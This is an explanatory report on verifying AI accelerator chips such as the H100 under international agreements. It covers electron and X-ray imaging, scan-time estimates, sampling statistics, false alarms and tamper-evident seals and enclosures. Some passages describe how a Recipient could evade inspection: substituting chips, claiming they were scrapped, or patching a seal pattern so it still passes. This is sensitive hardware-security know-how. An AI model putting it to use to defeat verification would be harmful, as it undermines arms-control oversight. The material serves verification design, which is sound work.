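Microscopes can show differences in a chip's dopants, although earlier researchers assumed they could not. Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014) demonstrated this with a test chip in *Reversing stealthy dopant-level circuits*. Regions with different dopants charge differently under an electron or ion beam, so some look brighter than others. Engineers already used this effect to find faults in chips.

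However, the inspector has to do more work to see it. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) says that the inspector must examine the contact layer as well as all the metal layers, and at a higher magnification. Dorschel and colleagues expect that getting consistently high-quality images of this kind across a whole die would be costly and difficult. The check is more realistic for a small circuit that the Verifier has a particular reason to suspect.

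### X-rays and other ways to spare the chip

Computed tomography combines X-ray images from many angles into a three-dimensional picture, as a hospital scanner does. A laboratory can use it on a chip without removing any layers. In principle, the Verifier could scan a chip, return it and scan it again a year later.

Resolution is the main difficulty with machines that fit in an ordinary laboratory. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) says that commercial machines typically resolve details of 300 nanometres to 1 micrometre. With a new detector, an experimental machine could image 160-nanometre features in a chip. Scanning the same region with the previous detector had taken about 240 hours, whereas a chip factory usually wants an answer within about a day. The new detector is an advance, but the narrowest wires in an H100 are about a tenth as wide as the features it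 imaged.

Such machines could still help check the package. The connections between an accelerator's main die and its memory stacks are tens of micrometres apart, so a commercial machine should be able to show a missing die or a badly replaced one, though it would not show a single cut wire inside the processor.

Ptychography gives much sharper images. The instrument moves an X-ray beam across the sample in overlapping steps and records how the sample scatters it at each position. A computer then works out an image that fits all the recorded patterns. Because the steps overlap, neighbouring patterns constrain one another, and the image can show details smaller than the beam. The best results come from a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very intense X-rays. Few Verifiers have one, and they would have to bring the chips to it.

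It is also slow, which limits how much of a sample it can cover. *X-ray multibeam ptychography at up to 20 keV* (2024) used six beams at once and reached an estimated resolution of 37 nanometres in a single flat image of a catalyst. An earlier three-dimensional scan of a similar catalyst reached about 56 nanometres on a sample 15 micrometres across. An 814 mm² die has about 4.6 million times the area of that sample.

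Scans are getting faster. Wirtensohn, Flenner and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Ptychographic Near-Field Computed Tomography*, cut the scanning overhead by a factor of 11 by rotating the sample continuously instead of stopping at each angle. The whole scan speeds up by less, because overhead is only part of the total time. They designed the system for biological samples, and even an elevenfold speedup would be small beside a factor of 4.6 million.

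A chip's flat shape also causes a problem for ordinary tomography, which turns the sample until the X-rays have to pass through it edge-on. A chip 28 millimetres wide blocks far too many of them. Laminography tilts the axis of rotation so that the beam always passes through the thin direction. According to *Laminography as a tool for imaging large-size samples with high resolution* (2024), researchers have combined laminography with ptychography to image chips at the Swiss Light Source, a synchrotron. They would have to scan a larger sample piece by piece and join the results.

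Reconstruction also takes a lot of computing. According to the 2024 paper, the work for one kind of reconstruction is on the order of *N*⁴, where *N* is the number of points along each side of the volume and also roughly the number of viewing angles. Doubling *N* therefore multiplies the work by 16. At 10 nanometres per point, an H100 die would have more than 2.8 million points along each side.

Infrared imaging is a cheaper compromise. Infrared light passes through silicon, so a microscope can image the circuitry from the back of the chip. It can't resolve individual transistors in a modern chip, but standard cells are much larger, and *Rapid mapping of digital integrated circuit logic gates* describes an attempt to identify gates this way using several wavelengths. Dorschel and colleagues mention proposals to build optical markers into each type of cell so that the types are easier to distinguish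 under infrared light. A Verifier could then check every chip without damaging any, but only if the designer had included the markers.

### How long a full scan would take

For now, the Verifier needs an electron microscope to see the smallest features across a whole AI chip. The time for one layer depends on the die's area *A*, the width of each pixel *d*, the number of pixels that each beam records per second *r*, and the number of beams *b*:

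time = *A* / (*d*² × *r* × *b*).

An 814 mm² die has an area of 8.14 × 10¹⁴ square nanometres. With pixels 10 nanometres wide, one layer takes 8.14 × 10¹² pixels. A single beam recording 10 million pixels a second needs

8.14 × 10¹² / 10⁷ = 814,000 seconds ≈ 9.4 days.

Twenty layers would take about six months. The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Area | Pixel width | Pixels per second per beam | Beams | Time per layer |
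|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole die | 10 nm | 10 million | 1 | 9.4 days |
| Whole die | 5 nm | 10 million | 1 | 38 days |
| Whole die | 10 nm | 1 million | 1 | 94 days |
| Whole die | 40 nm | 10 million | 1 | 14 hours |
| Whole die | 10 nm | 10 million | 91 | 2.5 hours |
| 1 mm² | 10 nm | 10 million | 1 | 17 minutes |

Ten-nanometre pixels are probably the coarsest that would work for the lowest wiring layers of an H100. The wires there repeat about every 30 nanometres, so each wire and the gap beside it would together span about three pixels. The upper layers have much wider wires, so the Verifier could scan those layers with larger pixels in a fraction of the time.

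Ten million pixels a second is fast for a single beam, since it leaves only 100 nanoseconds for each pixel. In less time, the detector collects fewer electrons and the image is noisier. The laboratory may have to scan more slowly or scan the layer several times, particularly when looking for a small change in a crowded area.

The formula also leaves out everything the microscope does between images, when it has to move and refocus. If each image is 10,000 pixels wide and 10,000 high, it covers a square 100 micrometres on each side, and one layer of an H100 needs more than 81,000 images, over 80 times the maximum of 1,000 that *CRESS* gives. The images also have to overlap, and an overlap of 10 per cent in both directions adds nearly a quarter to the number of pixels.

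More beams can make up for much of this. The German instrument maker Zeiss sells an electron microscope with 91 beams, which at the same speed per beam would finish a layer in two and a half hours. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that some of the machines that draw chip patterns have 260,000 beams. This suggests that microscopes might be able to use many more. Unlike those machines, though, a microscope also has to detect the electrons that come back from each beam without confusing them with those from neighbouring beams.

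A well-equipped laboratory might therefore scan one chip in days, plus preparation time. Scanning time alone is a poor reason to rule out inspection by a state. It is harder to show that the laboratory could prepare every layer cleanly and interpret the images correctly, and published experiments have not shown this for any chip like an H100.

### Whether anyone can verify a finished AI chip

Harack and colleagues think that verifying a finished advanced chip is not technically feasible. They know of no way to image tens of billions of transistors across dozens of layers without destroying the chip. They add that even if a state took dozens of chips apart, the rest might still contain a backdoor, because nobody can prove two chips identical.

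*Verifying International Agreements on AI* is more hopeful. It proposes destructive analysis of a random sample, and suggests three ways to speed it up:

- **Different layers at once.** The laboratory takes several copies of the chip, stops at a different layer in each and scans them all together.
- **Several samples at once.** It scans the same layer on more than one chip, which also helps to remove noise.
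- **Different parts of a layer at once.** It uses many beams, or cuts the chip into pieces and scans them separately.

It also suggests scanning only certain components, such as the module that stores the chip's key and checks its firmware.

The two papers reach different conclusions partly because they start from different assumptions:

| | Harack and colleagues | *Verifying International Agreements on AI* |
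|---|---|---|
| What the Verifier wants | Proof that a chip complies, or that every other chip is the same | Strong evidence from a random sample |
| Cheating it has in mind | Anything from widespread alteration to a single altered device | Large-scale AI work on thousands of chips for months |
| What the Verifier can destroy | No chip that a state wants to use | A sample, with extra copies to save time |
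| What the Verifier examines | The whole chip | Perhaps only the security components |
| Access to the design | Companies and states will guard it closely | Designers disclose the relevant parts |
| When it could work | Not with known methods, unless the parties build the chip together | After more research, and at considerable expense |

In a footnote, Harack and colleagues accept that random inspection could seriously constrain the Recipient if it had to alter many chips. They regard inspection as hopeless when one altered chip is enough, for example if that chip sits inside a protected group and gives an outsider access to the secret data the group shares. The two papers are compatible on this point, because the number of chips the Verifier would have to destroy depends on how many the Recipient altered.

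Most Verifiers also do not need proof that two chips are identical. No two chips are physically identical, which makes fingerprints possible. The Verifier cares whether they contain the same circuit, and a good chance of finding a difference may be enough to deter a covert adversary.

But the proposal to scan different layers on different chips has a serious weakness after handover. If the laboratory uses 20 chips to cover 20 layers, and the Recipient has altered one layer of one of those chips, the laboratory has only a one in 20 chance of scanning the altered layer on that chip. The method works well if a factory put the same Trojan in every chip, a case that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* has to consider because it does not assume that the manufacturer is trustworthy. To catch alterations to individual chips, the Verifier would have to scan every relevant layer of each chip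 it destroys, which would require more beams instead of more chips.

Limiting the scan to the security components saves far more time. If they occupy one square millimetre, a single beam could cover 20 layers in under six hours, not counting preparation. Scanning several chips would then be practical, and people could check most of the doubtful images by hand.

The Verifier has to be sure that it is scanning the right part of the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that the security module could be a decoy, so the Verifier must confirm that the module controls the rest of the chip. A Recipient could also leave the module untouched and cut the wires that carry its decisions to the processor, so the scan would have to follow those wires to their ends. Without the design files, the Verifier would need a full scan of at least one chip to trace them.

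*Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists matching a scanned layout to its design among the unsolved research problems, and calls strong assurance about hardware technically ambitious. Harack and colleagues also call for research into the practical limits of inspection after manufacture. They note that laboratories can already reliably image single-layer chips with much larger features, which is one reason to consider using simpler chips for the most sensitive jobs.

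On present evidence, Harack and colleagues are right about today's AI chips if the Verifier is a rival state that has no design files and must rule out even one altered device. The more hopeful view is plausible if the Verifier is American, has Nvidia's files, and is looking for a change to a known security circuit that was made on a large share of the chips. Nvidia could test this view fairly cheaply by having a few H100s altered with an ion beam, mixing them with untouched ones, and asking a laboratory to find the changes without telling it which chips were altered.

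## How many chips to test, and what an alarm proves

Imaging one AI chip can take a laboratory days and destroys the chip, so the Verifier can't image every chip in a shipment of, say, 10,000. It has to test a random sample and infer the condition of the rest. How large a sample it needs depends mostly on how many chips the Recipient must alter to get what it wants.

### The arithmetic of a sample

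Let *f* be the share of chips that the Recipient has altered, and *s* the test's sensitivity, which is the chance that it detects an alteration when there is one. If the Verifier picks a chip at random, the chance that the chip is altered and fails the test is *fs*. The chance that *n* tests all find nothing is (1 − *fs*)ⁿ, so the chance of catching at least one altered chip is

1 − (1 − *fs*)ⁿ.

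To reach a target *p*, the Verifier needs at least

*n* = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *fs*).

Suppose the Recipient has 10,000 chips and has altered 1 per cent of them, and the Verifier wants a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. With a perfect test, *n* is ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1, so the Verifier needs 299 tests. It needs 332 if the test catches 90 per cent of altered chips, and 598 if it catches half. The formula applies when the Verifier can draw the same chip more than once. If the Verifier sets each chip aside after testing, 294 perfect tests are enough.

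The number of tests needed hardly depends on the size of the fleet if the altered share stays the same. With 1 per cent of a million chips altered, the Verifier would still need about 299 tests. But if the Recipient needs only 100 altered chips regardless of fleet size, a larger fleet makes them harder to find. In a fleet of a million, those 100 chips are only 0.01 per cent, and the Verifier needs about 29,500 tests.

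The sensitivity is harder to know than the other numbers because it depends on which altered chips the Recipient installed. If the Recipient has practised against the test and kept only the chips that pass, a test with a published sensitivity of 90 per cent might detect only 5 per cent of the installed altered chips. The Verifier would then need nearly 6,000 tests instead of 332.

One contributor to *Designing and implementing malicious hardware*, a thread on a cryptography mailing list, argued that sampling would not work at all. Sampling theory assumes that the events of interest occur at random, but a malicious chip misbehaves very rarely and at moments its designer chose. This objection is a good reason not to rely on checking a small share of a chip's outputs. It matters less when inspectors draw whole chips from a list, because the draw is random even if the Recipient chose carefully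 which chips to alter.

### When the test destroys the chip

The table assumes a perfect test, a fleet of 10,000 chips and the price of $30,000 per H100 used earlier.

| Altered chips | Tests for a 95 per cent chance of catching one | Value of the chips destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 | $0.9 million |
| 100 | 294 | $8.8 million |
| 10 | 2,588 | $78 million |
| 1 | 9,500 | $285 million |

If only one chip is altered, the chance of finding it equals the share of the fleet that the Verifier tests. A test with 90 per cent sensitivity could not reach the 95 per cent target even if the Verifier used it on every chip.

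A state could probably accept the loss of 294 chips, about 3 per cent of the fleet. Laboratory time may be a bigger problem. At the speeds estimated earlier, a 91-beam microscope would take about 50 hours to scan 20 layers of one H100, so 294 chips would take 20 months. If the laboratory scanned only one square millimetre of security circuits on each chip, a single-beam microscope could finish in about ten weeks, not counting preparation.

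A clean result from a sample of 294 chips shows that the Recipient is unlikely to have altered 100 or more, since the sample would then have had less than a 5 per cent chance of missing them all. If the Recipient had altered 50, the same sample would have missed them all about 22 per cent of the time, so a clean result does not certify any of the surviving chips.

The Recipient can also alter chips after the laboratory has finished, so the Verifier has to keep sampling. Destroying 294 chips every quarter would use up more than a third of the fleet in three years. If the Recipient needs its altered chips for the whole three years, the Verifier could destroy 25 a quarter instead and have about the same 95 per cent chance of catching one by the end. But the first round would have only a 22 per cent chance of catching one, and the Recipient might finish its work before the Verifier did.

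### Violations that need many chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes an inspection scheme for large training runs. Sampling suits these runs because they need many chips. Firmware would interrupt each chip at random moments and save a hash of the part of the AI model in its memory. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips, either in the data centre or at a neutral site. They would check each chip's serial number, copy the saved hashes and look for signs of tampering with the logging. The Recipient would then have to match each hash to the records of a permitted training run.

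If a run takes *H* operations in total, each chip performs *a* operations a day and the run lasts *T* days, it needs *H*/(*aT*) chips. For a fleet of *C* chips, Shavit's calculation amounts to using the sampling formula with

*f* = *H* / (*aTC*) and *s* = 1 − e^(−*rt*),

where *r* is the average number of hashes a chip saves per day and *t* is the number of days between inspections. The sensitivity here is the chance that a chip used in the run has saved at least one hash from it. With one hash every ten days and monthly inspections, that chance is 95 per cent.

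A run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations would need 314 H100s for a year. If the Recipient owns 100,000, Shavit calculates that 771 inspections over the year would give a 90 per cent chance of catching the run. By the same formula, an equal chance of catching a run of 10²⁴ operations, the strict limit in the treaty mentioned earlier, would take about 7,600 inspections. These figures apply to runs that go well past the legal limit, because a hash saved before a run reached the limit doesn't prove a violation. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the limit, and suggests that the Verifier halve its threshold to compensate.

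The Recipient gains little by using fewer chips for a longer run. If it uses 1 per cent of its chips and the Verifier makes 230 inspections during the run, the chance of detection is 90.1 per cent. If it uses a hundredth as many chips for a hundred times as long, the Verifier makes a hundred times as many inspections, and the chance of detection is still 90.0 per cent. Shavit also proves that using more chips for less time makes detection more likely.

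Splitting the run between companies works better. If a government makes ten companies each contribute a few chips, an inspector who visits only one company will see a much smaller share. Shavit proposes treating all the chips in the world as one fleet, which requires far more inspections. To catch a run of about 10²⁵ operations among 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. Shavit assumes that one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, so this would take about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, had 280 in 2021.

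At that rate an inspector checks four or five chips every working day, which leaves time to read logs and look for damage but not to image the silicon. Destroying 232,000 chips a year at $30,000 each would cost about $7 billion. The estimate therefore depends on Shavit's claim that most hardware attacks damage a chip in ways the Recipient could hardly hide, especially if the chip has tamper-evident packaging. That claim is plausible for attacks that disturb the package, but much less so for a firmware flaw or a chip altered in the factory. If the Recipient disabled the logging on every chip in the run and inspectors could spot only half of those chips, they would need about 1,470 inspections instead of 771.

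No current chip saves hashes in this way, so Harack and colleagues mostly set the scheme aside. They do expect random inspections to be feasible with a reasonable number of inspectors, and cite Shavit's calculations.

### Violations that need only one

Sampling is much less likely to detect the case that worries Harack and colleagues, in which a single altered chip exposes the secrets of a whole protected group. The 299 tests that were enough when 100 chips were altered have only a 3 per cent chance of finding the altered chip when there is just one. By the deterrence formula given earlier, that chance deters the Recipient only if it stands to lose more than 33 times what it would gain, a loss that a government might fear but a shell company would not.

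The Verifier is more likely to catch an altered chip if it knows where that chip would have to be. Suppose an agreement limits the size of clusters, and only 200 of the 10,000 chips are in positions where they could carry data from one cluster to another. Testing 190 of those gives a 95 per cent chance of catching a single altered one. But the Verifier needs a reliable map of the connections between chips, and Shavit leaves open how inspectors could later confirm which chips a data centre had connected to each other.

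### How a Recipient can spoil the sample

If 1 per cent of the chips in a fleet are altered, a random sample of 299 will contain only about three altered chips on average. The Recipient can defeat the test by keeping those few chips out of the laboratory.

The Recipient can evade sampling most simply by choosing the sample itself, since it will then offer only unaltered chips. If the Verifier chooses, the Recipient can send a different chip in place of the one requested. The Verifier therefore needs a register of all the chips, each with an identity the Recipient can't easily copy. Harack and colleagues suggest putting a secret key in each chip for remote checks, but note that the security of such keys is in doubt. Measuring a chip's physical fingerprint would help, if the Verifier has a record of it from before handover.

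Chips missing from the register cannot be selected for testing. When Shavit wrote in 2023, companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips that governments might be unable to locate.

The Recipient also has reason to distrust a Verifier that picks chips freely. Harack and colleagues warn that a state might request access to a site for reasons unrelated to the agreement. The two parties can avoid this by drawing the sample jointly. Each secretly picks a number from 0 to 9,999, adds a long random string to it, and sends the other a hash of the combination. The string prevents the other party from finding the number by trying all 10,000. They then reveal their numbers, add them and keep the last four digits. If the Recipient picked 7,214 and the Verifier 5,630, the sum is 12,844 and they test chip 2,844. Neither party can steer the result, as long as refusing to reveal a number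 counts as a failed inspection.

The draw should happen only when inspectors are ready to take the chips, because with a day's notice the Recipient could restore approved firmware or prepare a substitute. Inspectors would ideally watch staff remove each chip and keep it in sight until it reached the laboratory. Cankaya wants the optical parts of his monitoring system to be easy to swap out, so that inspectors can take them to a laboratory at short notice. Shavit expects AI chips to be fairly easy to transport too, because their servers are removable.

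A Recipient can also claim that a selected chip broke down and was scrapped. This excuse is believable because, as Harack and colleagues point out, AI chips often need maintenance or fail entirely. Three missing chips out of 299 would hardly look suspicious. The rule that the Recipient must return every broken chip would help here too, as long as the Verifier counted any chip the Recipient could not produce as a failed test. Broken chips are also the cheapest to dismantle, although the fault that broke them may have damaged the evidence.

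*Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a set of workshop notes on the Flashbots forum, combines several of these remedies. The notes concern new chips from an untrusted manufacturer, and suggest the following procedure:

1. The manufacturer lists every chip in a batch on a public blockchain. It may add some deliberately altered chips, with a sealed record of which ones they are.
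2. A public source of random numbers selects chips for destructive analysis. Whistleblowers can nominate others by putting down a deposit.
3. The testers publish their results, and the manufacturer opens the sealed record.
4. A second random draw assigns the remaining chips to buyers.

The second draw stops the manufacturer from sending an altered chip to a particular buyer. It has no use after handover, when the Recipient already has the chips.

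The planted chips are meant to expose testers who do not do the work, but they also measure the test's sensitivity. If the testers find all 20 of 20 planted chips, the Verifier can be 95 per cent confident that the sensitivity is at least 86 per cent for alterations of that kind. It would then plan for 347 tests instead of 299. The Verifier could infer little from this result about the test's sensitivity to a Recipient's alterations if they were harder to find than the planted ones.

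### False alarms

Some unaltered chips will also fail the test. If the false-alarm rate is 1 per cent, 299 tests of unaltered chips will produce about three false alarms on average. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 95 per cent, so an honest Recipient would almost always have to explain at least one alarm.

The chance that a particular failed chip is really altered depends on how common alterations are. If *q* is the false-alarm rate, that chance is

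*fs* / (*fs* + (1 − *f*)*q*).

The probability that a flagged chip has been altered depends on how common altered chips are. If a test flags 90 per cent of altered chips and 1 per cent of unaltered ones, that probability is slightly under half when 1 per cent of the chips are altered, and less than 1 per cent when one chip in 10,000 is.

The Verifier could tolerate a certain number of alarms. Cankaya recommends testing a verification system before deployment to learn what usually causes false alarms, and proposes an agreed allowance for one kind of fault in his own system. Suppose the Verifier similarly investigates only if at least eight of 299 chips raise an alarm. An honest Recipient would have eight or more alarms about 1 per cent of the time. But a Recipient with 1 per cent of its chips altered would cause about six alarms on average, even if the test caught every altered chip, and would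 be investigated only a quarter of the time. To keep false accusations near 1 per cent and still catch this Recipient 95 per cent of the time, the Verifier would need to test roughly 2,200 chips.

Giving the failed chips a second, different test is much cheaper. If both tests have a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent and their errors are independent, only one unaltered chip in 10,000 will fail both. If each test catches 90 per cent of alterations, 81 per cent of altered chips will fail both, and the Verifier needs to start with 369 chips. The second test could be destructive imaging, since the laboratory would have to destroy only about four chips from an honest Recipient, or about seven if 1 per cent of the chips were altered. The first test is harder, because nobody has published a non-destructive measurement that catches 90 per cent of alterations to an AI accelerator.

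Repeating the same test is less useful. It will clear a chip that failed because of a temporary disturbance, but an unaltered chip that is unusual may fail every time.

### Malfunction or cheating

Once the Verifier confirms that something is wrong with a chip, it still has to work out why. Cankaya compares the danger of reading too much into ambiguous technical evidence to the mistaken assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

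Some innocent explanations are easier to check than others. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites two studies, from 2011 and 2015, that found between about one and thirty random memory errors per billion hours of device operation. Even at the higher rate, 10,000 chips running for a year would have fewer than three errors in total. A Recipient that blamed cosmic rays for such errors every week would not be believable, although the figures are old and cover only one kind of fault. A cut wire beneath an opened package is much harder to explain as an accident than a memory error is.

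But even a cut wire does not show who cut it. The Recipient can blame the laboratory, which may have damaged the chip while removing its layers, or a company that handled the chip before delivery. A supplier that measured the chip just before handover can rebut the claim that it was altered before delivery. A treaty partner has no such measurements, so it can show at most that the chip differs from the claimed design.

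Destructive analysis also destroys much of the evidence. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming* raises the questions of how a tester could prove an accusation once the chip is gone, and how to guard against a tester who invents one. Stopping halfway would preserve part of the chip, but it would no longer work, so it could not use its secret key to prove its identity. The notes suggest a physical watermark, or carrying out the analysis in public, like a vote recount. Under a treaty, both parties could watch the work and keep copies of every image, which would at least settle whether the laboratory had examined the right chip.

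The parties can also decide in advance which failures need no investigation. In Cankaya's system, a Recipient that can't produce the data the Verifier asks for fails outright, while a calculation that gives a different answer when repeated leads to an investigation. The same division would suit chips, where failing to hand over a selected chip would be a breach and an odd measurement would prompt an investigation.

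Cankaya does not specify how to investigate, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests five increasingly severe responses to ambiguous findings. The last column applies them to a suspect chip.

| Response | What the Verifier does | Possible use with a suspect chip |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification | Asks for an explanation, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts | Request repair and temperature records |
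| Focused investigation | Uses its normal methods more intensively on the suspect site or activity | Test more chips from the same delivery or hall |
| More intrusive checks | Sees information that the agreement normally keeps confidential | Dismantle the chip jointly and compare it with the design files |
| Precautionary pause | Demands that the Recipient turn off some or all of its AI clusters | Keep the suspect cluster off until the laboratory reports |
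| Partial penalty | Applies part of a penalty, or applies it with some probability | Reduce future chip sales after repeated unexplained failures |

A focused investigation can require far fewer tests if the altered chips are close together. Finding one of 100 altered chips takes 294 perfect tests across a fleet of 10,000, but only 29 if the Verifier can narrow the search to the hall of 1,000 chips that contains them. Similarly, the IAEA recounts all the material at a nuclear facility after some ambiguous findings. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that the expense gives the Recipient a reason to avoid ambiguity, for example by keeping good records.

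The main risk is that a Recipient will answer each request slowly and finish a forbidden training run before the Verifier reaches the third or fourth response. A pause prevents this, but it is expensive for an honest Recipient, and a rival might demand one just to slow the Recipient down. The parties would therefore have to agree on how much evidence justifies each response, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* does not specify.

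Partial penalties deal with a Recipient that commits many small violations and can explain away each one. If every unexplained failure brought a tenth of the full penalty, ten of them would add up to the penalty for one proven breach.

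## Seals and enclosures that record an opening

An ion-beam edit may change only a few connections among 80 billion transistors, and functional tests, power measurements and even imaging can miss it. But to make the edit, the Recipient has to take the server apart, remove the cooling system and open the chip's package. A seal lets the Verifier look for signs of those steps, which is much easier than finding out whether the circuit is unaltered.

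An inspector can photograph a seal in seconds without the chip's design files. Reading a seal also does not damage the chip, so the Verifier can check every device in a data centre instead of a sample.

However, an intact seal proves less than a clean scan of the circuit would. It shows that nobody has physically altered the chip since the Verifier closed the enclosure, provided there was no other way in. It does not reveal a hardware Trojan that was already in the chip, and a Recipient can exploit a firmware flaw over the network without breaking the seal. As with electrical baselines, a treaty partner that first sees the chip in the Recipient's data centre can rule out only changes made after that.

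### The life of an enclosure

A seal can be as small as a sticker across a lid. An enclosure surrounds the whole device, and may contain sensors. Both go through the same stages:

| Stage | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | The maker builds the enclosure with some random feature that is hard to copy | The maker leaves a way in, or finds a way to make copies |
| Baseline reading | The Verifier closes the enclosure around a tested chip and records the random feature | Someone has already altered the chip, or later changes the record |
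| Handover | Carriers take the device to the Recipient | Cold, vibration or a flat battery sets off an alarm |
| Monitoring | Sensors watch for an opening, or an unpowered seal stays in place | The power fails, or a broken part needs repair |
| Later reading | The Verifier measures the same feature again | The Recipient has fitted a new enclosure, or supplies an old reading |
| Decision | The Verifier compares the two readings | Wear looks like tampering, or the Verifier tolerates too large a difference |

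The random feature protects against replacement of the whole enclosure. A serial number printed on a plastic seal gives little protection if the Recipient can buy another seal and print the same number on it.

A reading can be false even if the seal is genuine. If the Recipient photographs the seal, it can send a picture taken before it opened the device, so inspectors should bring their own camera. An electronic enclosure can sign its reading together with a fresh random number, as in attestation, but the Verifier then has to trust the key inside the enclosure.

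Any sensors have to stay powered in transit, which *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* compares with keeping goods refrigerated during shipping. Anderson notes in *Tamper Resistance* that aircraft holds can reach −40 °C, so a device that destroys itself when frozen can't be shipped reliably through normal channels. He and his colleagues bought security modules on eBay and found that they no longer worked when they arrived.

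Repairs are a problem because they give someone a legitimate reason to open the device. Banks learned this from the security modules that protect customers' PINs, where the maintenance engineer was the hardest attacker to defend against. Anderson writes that by about 2000 the better products kept batteries and other serviceable parts outside a sealed core. An AI server is harder to divide this way because the accelerators themselves break down.

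### Random patterns that a camera can read

Glitter in clear varnish makes a cheap seal. The Verifier paints it over a screw or the edge of a lid and photographs it. The Recipient has to break the varnish to open the device, and would struggle to put every flake back in the same place at the same angle.

Laboratories have made much finer patterns. *Synthesis of a Semiconducting 2D Material for Novel Strong PUFs* (2023) describes the first optical PUF, from 2002, which consisted of glass spheres scattered at random in epoxy. A laser shone through it produces a speckled pattern that depends on the beam's position. Nobody had cloned it, but it was hard to measure and calibrate. *Self-assembled physical unclonable function labels based on plasmonic coupling* (2023) reports labels made from random clusters of nanoparticles, which an inexpensive 3D-printed device can read.

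The Verifier needs a rule for deciding whether two readings match. Software usually turns each image into a string of bits and counts how many bits differ between the two strings. As with fingerprints in silicon, repeated readings of one pattern would ideally be identical, but *Optical identification using physical unclonable functions* (2023) notes that temperature and ageing can make them differ. Even a small shift in position can change many bits, so *Quantifying the Sensitivity and Unclonability of Optical Physical Unclonable Functions* (2022) aligns the images before comparing them.

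Suppose each image gives 1,000 independent bits, and repeated readings of an untouched seal differ in about 100. A different seal would differ in about 500, with a standard deviation of

√1,000 / 2 ≈ 16.

How well a seal reveals tampering depends on how the Verifier reads it. If the Verifier rejects any seal that differs in more than 250 bits, a replacement has practically no chance of passing by luck. But a Recipient that cut through 5 per cent of the pattern and patched it would change only about 25 of the 50 bits there. The total number of differing bits would rise from 100 to about 120, and the seal would pass. The Verifier would notice the patch if it compared the images region by region, because half the bits in that region would differ instead of the usual tenth.

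Researchers at Purdue University used machine learning to make this comparison. SPIE's *AI-powered optical detection to thwart counterfeit chips* (2024) describes their system, RAPTOR, which reads patterns of gold nanoparticles embedded in chip packaging. It measures the 1,540 pairwise distances among the 56 largest particles, then compares these distances and the particles' sizes before and after possible tampering. The researchers designed it to distinguish malicious damage from natural changes, such as those caused by heat and humidity.

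RAPTOR detected tampering in 97.6 per cent of cases under the worst conditions tested, 6.4 percentage points better than the best of three older methods. But the tests simulated tampering on a computer, using 10,000 images generated by modifying real microscope pictures, so they do not show how RAPTOR would perform against someone who practised opening and restoring real packages. The SPIE paper also gives no separate figure for how often RAPTOR would flag an untouched package.

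A pattern on top of an AI accelerator would also be hard to photograph, because the cooling system covers it. The Verifier could put the pattern across the edge of the package or on the outside of the server, but would then have to make sure that nobody could get inside by another route.

### Meshes that double as a fingerprint

Security modules for banks use electrical sensors to detect an opening. IBM's 4758, a leading model in the early 2000s, had a flexible sheet containing four overlapping zigzag conductors. IBM embedded the sheet in a chemically similar material so that an intruder cutting into the device would have trouble finding the conductors. If the conductors were damaged, the device erased its keys. Anderson and his students studied the 4758 from 2000 to 2005 and never found a way to attack its hardware, although they found flaws in the banking software that ran on it.

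A mesh of this kind needs a battery. In 2018 Vincent Immler and colleagues published B-TREPID, an enclosure that does not. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, which Immler co-wrote, explains the general principle:

1. Small manufacturing differences give each enclosure unique electrical properties.
2. When the device starts, it measures these properties and calculates a secret key from them.
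3. The key decrypts information that the device needs, such as its firmware.
4. While the device runs, the same circuits monitor the enclosure and delete the key if they detect tampering.
5. If someone damages the enclosure while the power is off, the next measurement produces the wrong key and the information stays encrypted.

The mesh is therefore a PUF that protects everything inside it, unlike a PUF in silicon, which can identify a chip but does not protect the rest of the chip.

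Measurements vary a little with temperature, so the device has to correct small errors before it calculates the key. An untouched device may fail to start in the cold if it corrects too few errors, but correcting too many may also hide the effect of a very small hole. James Petrie and Onni Aarne point out in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that calculating the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks, while active sensors can respond in roughly a millisecond. A device that has to react to an intrusion while it is running needs both the key and active sensors.

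The Verifier also has to distinguish a damaged enclosure from an ordinary chip failure, because the chip can no longer sign its reports in either case. The Verifier would have to inspect every device that stopped signing, or require the Recipient to return it.

### Radio waves inside the case

A mesh has to fit closely around the device, which is difficult for a whole server. Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Tamper Radio*, used radio waves instead. They put two antennas in a closed metal case, sent a signal from one to the other and measured its strength at 500 frequencies between 2 and 9 gigahertz. The waves bounce around the case on the way, so an object that enters the case alters the signal.

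To compare a reading with the baseline, they calculated a difference at each frequency. If *H* is the strength of the signal now and *H*₀ was its strength at the baseline, the difference is

*d* = 1 − 2*HH*₀ / (*H*² + *H*₀²).

*d* is zero if nothing has changed, about 0.006 if the signal has weakened by a tenth, and 0.2 if it has weakened by half. The system averages *d* over all the frequencies and raises an alarm if the average is too high.

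A robot then lowered needles through small holes in the lid. In an empty metal box, the system reliably detected a needle 0.1 millimetres thick once it was 16 millimetres inside. A running server was harder to monitor because its fans moved and its temperature changed with its workload. Staat and colleagues took 300 readings of normal operation and discarded the 30 per cent of frequencies that varied most. In a ten-day test, the system could then detect a needle 1 millimetre thick inserted 40 millimetres into the server. At some moments the readings with and without the needle still overlapped slightly, so the system could not have detected it then.

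Two antennas did not cover the whole server. The needle could enter at 170 of the holes, but the ten-day test used only 117, mostly because the signal hardly reached the others. Detection was also less sensitive close to the walls. The server's main circuit board sits near the bottom of the case, so its underside would probably be exposed. More antennas could cover some of these gaps, though Staat and colleagues thought protecting the underside might require a different server design.

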